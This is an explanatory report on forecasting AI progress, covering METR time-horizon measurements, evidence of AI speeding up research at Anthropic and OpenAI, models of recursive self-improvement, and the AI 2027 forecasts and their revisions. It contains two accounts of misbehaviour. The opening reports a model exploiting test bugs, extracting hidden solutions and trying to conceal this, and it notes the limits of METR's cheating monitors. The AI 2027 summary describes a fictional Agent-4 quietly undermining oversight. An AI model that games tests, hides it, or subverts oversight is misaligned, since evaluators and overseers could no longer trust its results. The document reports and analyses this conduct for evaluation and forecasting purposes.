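A model can pass a test without doing the task. During METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. Its rate of cheating was the highest METR had seen in any publicly tested model. Counting those runs as successes would make long tasks look easier for the model than they are. The Decoder reports that the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how those runs were treated. That range covers 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of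 progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then check before METR finalises the score. This works while the cheating is easy to recognise. METR judged from its wider evaluation that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models, and it found it reassuring that the cheating was obvious. A later model that cheated more discreetly could get a believable but wrong time horizon.

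### Clean tests and messy work

METR can run thousands of trials because a program marks the results, but this restricts the kind of task it can use. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that one can therefore learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He quotes the METR paper's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones: they leave little room for judging what a good result would be, involve no cooperation or competition with others, and rarely penalize a mistake or require careful use of a limited resource.

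METR accepts most of this. It says in its FAQ that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, partly because the test tasks are less messy than real work. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original paper, and in later research they did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic marking. The human times are also for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and a person who already knows the code would often finish much sooner.

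METR's defence is that the trend could still hold even if horizons are shorter on other work. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied a rougher version of its method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. This supports extrapolating each kind of work separately, but it makes a single date for AGI harder to extrapolate, since AGI has to do nearly all of them.

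METR has also tried a test that compares what AI models and people achieve for the same money, instead of grading the AI pass or fail. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave AI models up to $10,000 a run to improve on a recent record, then estimated the budget below which an AI gets more improvement for the money than a person does. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that this break-even budget was at most $3,300, compared with about $250,000 of human effort in the project so far.

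At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of a person's time, so the result isn't far out of line with a time horizon of a day or two. But it suggests that an AI working alone gets stuck well before a research community would. METR didn't test any model newer than Opus 4.8.

### What happens inside OpenAI and Google

Naam goes further than Witkin by comparing test results with data on real work. OpenAI and Google have published how often their AI systems succeed at tasks their researchers give them. Naam estimates that the horizon at 80% success is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. The horizons implied by ECI scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively, and he argues that the gap is growing.

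Some of the gap comes from how people measure the time a human needs. Naam cites an estimate that an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times faster than the people METR hires, which alone would reduce his gaps to factors of about four and three. His benchmark figures are also projections. METR's last direct measurement at 80% success was four hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's, even though those companies were using newer models. By any of these comparisons, AI looks much more capable on the tests than it is at its developers' own work.

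OpenAI's November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gives success rates for March and October. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded alone 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Taking three and six hours as typical lengths and drawing METR's kind of curve through each pair of points gives a rough horizon for real work:

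| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 19 months |

The estimate in the 80% row is unreliable because it lies far outside the range of task lengths used to calculate it, but it is close to Naam's 16 minutes and supports his claim that reliable work is improving slowly. The 50% row supports his opponents, because the length of real research task that AI systems complete half the time has been doubling about as fast as on METR's tests, though from a lower level.

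The two rows can differ this much because some failures have nothing to do with task length. If one request in ten is impossible as the researcher wrote it, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, however short the tasks are. Better models may solve many more of the hard tasks and still fail on badly specified ones.

Success rates also vary widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs, but only 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. Between August and October, they completed 69% of communication tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

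OpenAI's data have weaknesses that METR's don't. In an earlier post from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI explained that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, that task lengths were estimated instead of timed, and that the figures left out tasks with unclear outcomes. In that earlier data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The rise since March exaggerates progress if they learned to avoid hopeless requests, and understates it if they started to hand over harder work.

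If we repeat the extrapolation from 2 hours 21 minutes in October 2026, with task length doubling every five months, AI would reach a work-month in about May 2029 and a work-year in about November 2030. Using OpenAI's data instead of METR's makes the forecast about two years later if a 50% success rate is enough. If the forecaster requires 80% success and assumes the slow rate of doubling, the work-year is more than 20 years away.

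### Where the curve stops

Any of these trends could level off, and the data so far wouldn't show it. METR found that an exponential curve fits its original series much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It didn't settle on an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens, because tiny differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

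For example, suppose horizons follow an S-shaped logistic curve that levels off at 167 hours, or one work-month. The growth rate would fall in proportion to the share of that ceiling already reached. At 16 hours, horizons would still be growing at 90% of their original rate, and a doubling time of 4 months would have lengthened to only 4.4. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, or 3.5 to 5.3 months, which is too wide to distinguish this curve from one that never flattens. With a ceiling of 2,000 hours, the slowdown at 16 hours would be less than 1%.

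Forecasters who expect the trend to continue until AGI and sceptics who expect it to stop at two weeks or three months therefore both need a reason from outside the trend. The forecasters might believe that companies can keep adding computing power or that AI will take over more of its own development.

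## Studies of AI speeding up AI research

Since at least 1965, people have expected AI to speed up its own development. That year, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he reasoned, this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

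In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that AI that improves itself won't necessarily make progress accelerate. Better machines make research faster, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Progress speeds up only if the machines improve faster than the problems get harder.

### A simple model of the feedback loop

Imagine a company where AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that only the software can improve. If they find a way to run the same AI with half the computation, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever total research effort, counted from the beginning of the field, doubles. Then:

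1. To double efficiency once more, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the doubling before it.
3. After each doubling, twice as many AI researchers are at work.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

Progress speeds up if r is more than 1, because each doubling takes less time than the last, and slows down if r is less than 1. The table uses an assumed first doubling time of six months.

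| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Efficiency gain in two years | Efficiency gain in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 8-fold | 22-fold |
| 1 | The same | 16-fold | 256-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 31-fold | 240,000-fold |

With r at 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within four years and seven months. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so r would have to fall at some point, and nobody knows how far away that point is. The three cases are still fairly close together after two years, so someone outside the company might not be able to tell which one was happening until much later.

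Economists write the same model as an equation, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives as dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ, where A is software quality and E is research labour. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. λ measures how much extra labour helps, and is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes a constant times A^(λ−β). This rate rises over time only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

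### What is known about r

No company has automated all of its research, so estimates of r come from fields where people did the work. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Over that period, density doubled about twenty times while research effort doubled only about four times, so r for chips was roughly five. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find without r falling below 1, the threshold for an intelligence explosion. Chip progress didn't accelerate explosively, since people did the research and their numbers grew slowly.

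Estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1. In 2025 Tom Davidson, who had extended Cotra's model, and Thomas Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. The range is wide partly because researchers disagree about what to count as effort. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which is 1.6 doublings. If effort means research staff, and staff numbers double every year, r is 1.6. If effort also includes the computing power used for experiments, and the combined total grows fourfold a year (two doublings), r is 0.8.

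Cunningham and colleagues note that past discoveries in software, farming and chips haven't sped up new ones enough to keep growth rising with a fixed number of researchers. An explosion would therefore need AI to supply the extra research effort. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how likely that was. Some observers expect full automation and a rapid acceleration, while others see AI as another software tool for researchers.

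### Compute for experiments

In the simple model, research effort is only thinking. But AI researchers also test their ideas by training AI systems, which takes chips. If the number of researchers doubles and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has half as much computing power for experiments.

This could reverse the result. If effort depends equally on labour and experimental compute, doubling labour alone raises effort by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. With r at 1.2, that is 1.26 times as long, so progress slows down instead of speeding up. Progress would speed up only if r were above 2.

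People who expect an explosion reply that better algorithms let the same chips train more models of a given ability, so researchers can run more experiments, and that better researchers waste fewer of them. But some discoveries show their value only in very large models, and if the largest models keep growing, a useful test will need more compute too. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, used data from four AI companies to try to measure how well labour can replace compute. They found that it could do so easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that accounted for experiments near the size of the largest models.

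Human judgement could be a bottleneck too. If AI can write code and run experiments but lacks the taste to choose good ones, adding more AI will help less and less while the number of human researchers stays the same.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence of how much AI is already speeding up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

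METR had far more access to Anthropic than outsiders usually get. METR's own list of what it received, which thezvi reproduces, includes test scores for unreleased models, training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models and used them mostly to analyse data.

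METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends a good deal on which models METR counted. Three were unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An earlier estimate, in Anthropic's technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. According to Infobae, METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer models. As thezvi concedes, a reader looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview instead of a lasting change of pace.

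That would make a big difference to a forecast. In the spring, Todd had listed several reasons why a jump might be a one-off. It might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have caught up with its rivals. The company might also have trained an unusually large model, which would bring forward some future progress but couldn't be repeated at the same rate. Mythos cost users about five times as much, which suggested to him that it was about five times larger. The three later models make a one-off jump less likely, but only people with access to those models can check the scores.

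METR also tried other ways of analysing the data, and Bot Mutiny gives the range of results as 1.1, which is almost no change, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Some members of the team disagreed.

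The pace of AI progress has also nearly doubled before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the original index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with more use of reinforcement learning. If new methods could nearly double the pace in 2024, a doubling in 2026 isn't enough to show that AI is doing the research, so METR needed separate evidence about the cause.

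### What caused the speedup?

METR was confident that training compute wasn't responsible for the faster progress. Anthropic's use of it kept growing, but at a steady rate, which can't explain why progress sped up. This makes the other contributions look larger. Suppose half of the company's earlier progress came from growth in compute and half from everything else. If compute kept contributing at the same rate, everything else must have sped up 2.8 times for overall progress to speed up 1.9 times.

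"Everything else" includes new staff, better data, research breakthroughs and help from AI. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the first three may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, that means AI supplied 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

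The 80% figure is a judgement, and METR calls it very uncertain. METR couldn't compare Anthropic's research with the same research done without AI, so it had to infer the cause from interviews and internal records. Outsiders can't follow the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of it.

Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. But researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

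In informal Slack polls, employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people answered quickly, and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Employees may also have been thinking mainly of the work they give to Claude. A researcher who does half her job 12 times as fast and the other half at the old speed is only about 1.8 times as fast overall.

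METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't very confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Its estimate of the acceleration could be too high, because the index mostly covers tasks that are easy to mark, and progress on messier work may be slower. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are in practice.

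### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that evidence, which they did. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

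Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said revealing what was driving the speedup would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. The worry is reasonable, but the same details would let sceptics test the 80% figure. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also called off a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

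METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also benefits from good relations with companies whose models it wants to test. But its team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, and neither had Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That makes it less likely that METR's finding merely reflects its expectations.

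Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress, and the company plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. In August it said publicly that the speedup hadn't reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's private assessment was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

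In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic had crossed it by the time the study came out.

McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis in the coming weeks. Anthropic gave part of its view on 10 November, in a filing for its planned sale of shares. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's statement in the filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met it. Both statements can be true,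 because the earlier one was only about that model. But the claim in the filing is partly a forecast, since it relies on expected models, so it can't independently confirm METR's measurement.

### The 2025 trial and its successors

METR distrusts staff polls partly because of its own randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source programmers did 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. METR found that they took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and even afterwards they believed it had saved them about 20%.

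If programmers choose when to use AI, it might look helpful just because they gave it the easier tasks. A randomised trial can rule this out. But this trial tested early-2025 tools on a small group of programmers who knew their own projects so well that AI had less to add. It is no longer evidence that AI slows programmers down.

METR tried to repeat the trial in late 2025 and found that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others left out the tasks on which AI would have helped most. One told METR (2026) that they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. In its February 2026 progress report, METR concluded that newer models speed programmers up, that the true gain was probably larger than the raw data showed, and that this kind of trial had become unreliable.

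So researchers have gone back to asking people how much AI helps them, though they know the answers can be very wrong. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but they put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. The two can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

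Anthropic's surveys have given higher numbers. In March 2026 it asked 130 employees how much Mythos Preview increased their output, and the median answer was four times. Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the employees' answer and says that believing it would mean expecting AGI much sooner. It also raises the questions of what exactly employees were asked and how long they spent answering. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

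### Code, test scores and research tasks

Companies also publish measures that don't depend on anyone's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

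Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the figure implies for research as a whole. Assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before, he found that researchers became more than twice as productive in every economic model he tried. For example, if research output is the geometric mean of code and everything else a researcher does, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research when the other work stays the same. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, engineers would have had little reason to merge so much more of it unless the other work had grown too.

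The weak point is the value of a line of code, because AI often writes longer code than a person would, and engineers may now build small tools they would once have done without. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and says others at METR disagree.

Some of the largest gains come from a test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. AI should do unusually well on this test because the goal is clear, the computer can measure the result at once, and the model can try again as many times as needed. Researchers get much less feedback when they choose which model to train next or work out why a large training run failed.

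Anthropic also rates how much of its research Claude leads. According to thezvi, Todd extrapolated from these ratings that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. As with other percentages, though, growth could slow when only the hardest work remains.

OpenAI's success rates for tasks that agents complete alone are closer to everyday research, but they don't measure how much sooner the next model arrives. A company could hand over half of its tasks to AI and gain little if the other half determined the schedule. Naam's low estimates of what AI does reliably inside OpenAI and Google give more reason to doubt that handing over tasks saves much time, because somebody has to check the work and fix the failures.

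### From faster research to a self-sustaining loop

METR's study and the companies' measures all describe research in which people remain in charge and many inputs are growing at once. Anthropic, for example, kept adding computing power while METR measured its progress. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

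If training compute stopped growing, and compute had supplied half of Anthropic's old rate of progress, the current rate would immediately fall from 1.9 to 1.4 times the old one. Progress would then accelerate again only if each improvement in AI sped up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Otherwise it would slow down, even though AI still made every researcher far more productive than before.

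Keeping people in the process also limits the speedup. If they had to do a tenth of the work at their old pace, research could never go more than ten times faster, even if AI did the rest instantly. Good's argument avoids this limit only because he assumes a machine that is better than people at everything.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of the loop by following it around. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They multiply the strengths of these two links and add the effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. This second effect is usually a drag, because the easy discoveries come first. In symbols, with A for algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ for its rate of improvement and C for AI capabilities, acceleration sustains itself when:

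ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity rises when the second rises by 1%. If the total is 1, growth is exponential at a steady rate. If the total is below 1, the growth rate falls as algorithms improve.

Using data available in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at 9% per point. At 14 points a year, 9% per point compounds to a 3.3-fold yearly gain in productivity, and 15% to about sevenfold. By these estimates, AI was speeding up research substantially, but not enough to reach the threshold.

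The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Given METR's experience with such reports, the true figure may well be lower. Cunningham and colleagues also found plenty of evidence that the return had been rising, and they don't rule out that it will soon pass the threshold. Even then, the acceleration might be brief, because a shortage of chips, data or human judgement could push the return back down.

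The loop could also become self-sustaining without producing AGI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising the code that trains AI, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI might rapidly get better at improving its own training but only slowly get better at running a hospital or negotiating a contract. Someone who expects AGI soon after AI takes over AI research has to assume that these improvements carry over to other work, or that AI researchers would quickly find a way to make them carry over.

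## Forecasting models: AI 2027 and its revisions

Forecasting when AGI will arrive requires combining a trend in what AI can do with a guess about how much AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project has done this in unusual public detail. It published its first forecast in April 2025, revised it four times in the next 19 months, and explained each revision, so outsiders can see which assumptions moved the date.

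### The scenario

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, follow a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month:

1. In 2025, AI agents are unreliable assistants that can order a burrito. OpenBrain starts building the biggest data centres in the world.
2. It trains Agent-1 with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 200 times as much as GPT-4, and uses it to speed up AI research.
3. In early 2027, Agent-2 keeps learning after its initial training. Its successor, Agent-3, writes code better than the company's best engineers.
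4. Many copies of Agent-3 work in parallel, and research eventually goes ten times as fast.
5. That research produces Agent-4, which is better than people at all of AI research. Agent-4 quietly undermines the company's oversight while it designs Agent-5, and superintelligence arrives before 2028.

The story then splits into an ending where the race continues and one where people slow down. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Many readers also took the story seriously because of Kokotajlo's record. In 2021 he wrote a similar story about the years to 2026. He got many things wrong but correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs.

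The AI 2027 team had to pick one path for its story and chose a fast one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander described the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed, so he thought events would probably move more slowly.

### From a time horizon to a date

AI 2027 used a model to forecast when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, in a thirtieth of the time. The main method in AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* starts from METR's time horizons. The forecasters first guess how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need, then estimate when AI will reach it. That date depends on how fast horizons double, whether the doublings get faster, and how much AI speeds up research along the way.

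The forecasters argued that the doublings must eventually get faster, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog objected that an AI only has to beat what one person could do in a career. Someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on software engineering does ten years of it. If doublings continue at the recent pace, the horizon would grow from one year to ten in 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months. The reader is right that superhuman coding doesn't require an infinite horizon, but the doublings could still get faster for another reason. Todd, for example, suggests that an AI able to manage several weeks of work needs little more to manage several months.

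The date depends heavily on whether doubling times shrink. The table starts from Mythos Preview's four-hour horizon at 80% success in March 2026 and leaves out any help from AI with research. In the rows with shrinking doubling times, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as in the 2025 model.

| First doubling | Later doublings | Months to a one-year horizon | Months to a three-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
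|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Same length | 36 | 42 | Never |
| 4 months | Each 10% shorter | 24 | 27 | 40 |
| 5.5 months | Same length | 49 | 58 | Never |
| 5.5 months | Each 10% shorter | 34 | 37 | 55 |

In April 2026 Kokotajlo changed two of these inputs. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that he cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. If the doubling time stays constant, the lower requirement saves nine months and the faster pace saves another 13. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the lower requirement saves only about three months, because the horizon is growing much faster by then.

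The team estimated how long people would take to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence without AI's help, then divided by how much AI would speed them up. A commenter on the AI newsletter Interconnects, who found the scenario aggressive but plausible, estimated that the first part, reaching an AI that can do all AI research, would take perhaps five years of unaided human work. If research goes ten times as fast, that work would take six months. Nobody can check the five-year estimate or the tenfold speedup against experience, because no company has had a superhuman coder.

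### titotal's criticism

In June 2025 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. titotal mainly criticised the curve with shrinking doublings, which reaches infinity after ten times the first doubling time, wherever it starts. With a first doubling of four months, an AI that could manage only four-second tasks would reach a one-year horizon just 11 months after an AI that could manage four-hour tasks. With steady doubling, it would be almost four years behind. The model's date therefore depended very little on how capable AI was at the time. titotal also argued that the curve fitted past measurements poorly and that the team had not justified it well enough, given that they presented their story as the product of rigorous modelling.

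Lifland had already released a revised model on 8 June, which titotal agreed dealt with some of the objections, though not most. The team defended its reasons for expecting faster progress than METR's long-run trend: horizons had doubled about every four months since 2024, the trend might steepen further, and AI would help with research before it could do all the coding. The model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland's own was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes. In August 2026 he said he was glad he had made that adjustment.

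By then the AI Futures Project had conceded much of titotal's point. It wrote that people disagree strongly about how far the trend bends upward, which can lead to "vastly different predictions", and that fully automated coding may not correspond to any finite horizon. titotal had shown that the model gave little support for an early date, but this isn't evidence for a late one, and horizons kept doubling about every four months after the critique appeared.

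### Four revisions

| Published | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI: 2027 the most likely year; Kokotajlo's median 2028 | First forecast |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder: medians of late 2029 (Kokotajlo) and early 2032 (Lifland) | New model, with less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) | METR's revised tests and new models showed faster growth; Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon required |
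| August 2026 | Automated Coder: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) | Two new forecasting methods, and new estimates of the inputs |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: probably in 2027. TED-AI: 35–65% before 2028 | METR's study of Anthropic |

An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner fire all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is a harder milestone, because the company would have to prefer relying on it alone to employing the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecast in the last row has therefore moved earlier by more than it appears. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates of all the forecasters, had put even odds on a SAR before 2029.

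The rows also differ in their assumptions about governments and companies. Until August 2026 the team hadn't settled whether its forecasts allowed for a deliberate slowdown, and members made different assumptions. The August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, while the November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows it down much.

FutureSearch worked with the AI 2027 team on the original forecasts but preferred later dates. It says the team moved towards those later dates during 2025 (FutureSearch, 2026). Kokotajlo and Lifland then "snapped back" to earlier dates in early 2026.

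### "Officially postponed"

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* (November 2025), Marcus described AI 2027 as a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027 and soon kills everyone. He wrote that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't come this decade.

Marcus was right that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later. He was probably right about the decade too, since a few weeks afterwards Kokotajlo's median for automated coding alone was late 2029, and TED-AI, which the project treats as AGI, would have to come after that. But 2027 had only ever been the team's most likely single year, and even Kokotajlo's median had been a year later. The team added a note to the scenario that month to make this clear, though it had encouraged readers to treat 2027 as a firm date by putting the year in the title and calling the story its "best guess".

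After the December update, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticized several news articles for substantial errors, including one in *The Guardian* whose headline said a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction" of humanity. The forecasts are easy to misread in at least two ways. The "2027" of April 2025 was the most likely year for AGI, while the "late 2029" of December was the median for automated coding, so the two dates are not directly comparable. Also, the three-to-five-year delay the team announced for full coding automation was the difference between the old and new models' dates. Lifland's own median moved by only about two years, from 2030 for a superhuman coder to early 2032 for the slightly easier Automated Coder.

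The same post traces Kokotajlo's medians back to 2018, when he expected AGI around 2070. His median was about 2050 by early 2020 and 2030 by that November, although in 2020 he was forecasting a "point of no return" rather than AGI itself. It then stayed between 2027 and 2030 for four and a half years. His biggest revision came before ChatGPT was released and before METR had measured any time horizons.

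### How much does AI help programmers now?

Because the team had lost some confidence in time horizons, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to date an Automated Coder. Their favourite uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

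months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. This gives log₂(19/1), or 4.25 doublings, which take 21 months and end in May 2028. Changing one of his numbers at a time shows which of them matter:

| Changed input | Why someone might choose it | Automated Coder arrives |
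|---|---|---|
| None | | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 4 | Anthropic's staff survey in spring 2026 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now is 1.04 | The bottom of METR's range in its second trial | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth in Anthropic's survey answers | November 2027 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | The project's full model | September 2028 |

The most important input here is how much AI helps programmers today, and researchers' estimates of it differ enough to move the forecast date by more than two and a half years. METR's second trial failed to measure it reliably, although it might seem the easiest of the three inputs to measure. Kokotajlo treats the trial's lowest figure, 1.04, as roughly a lower bound.

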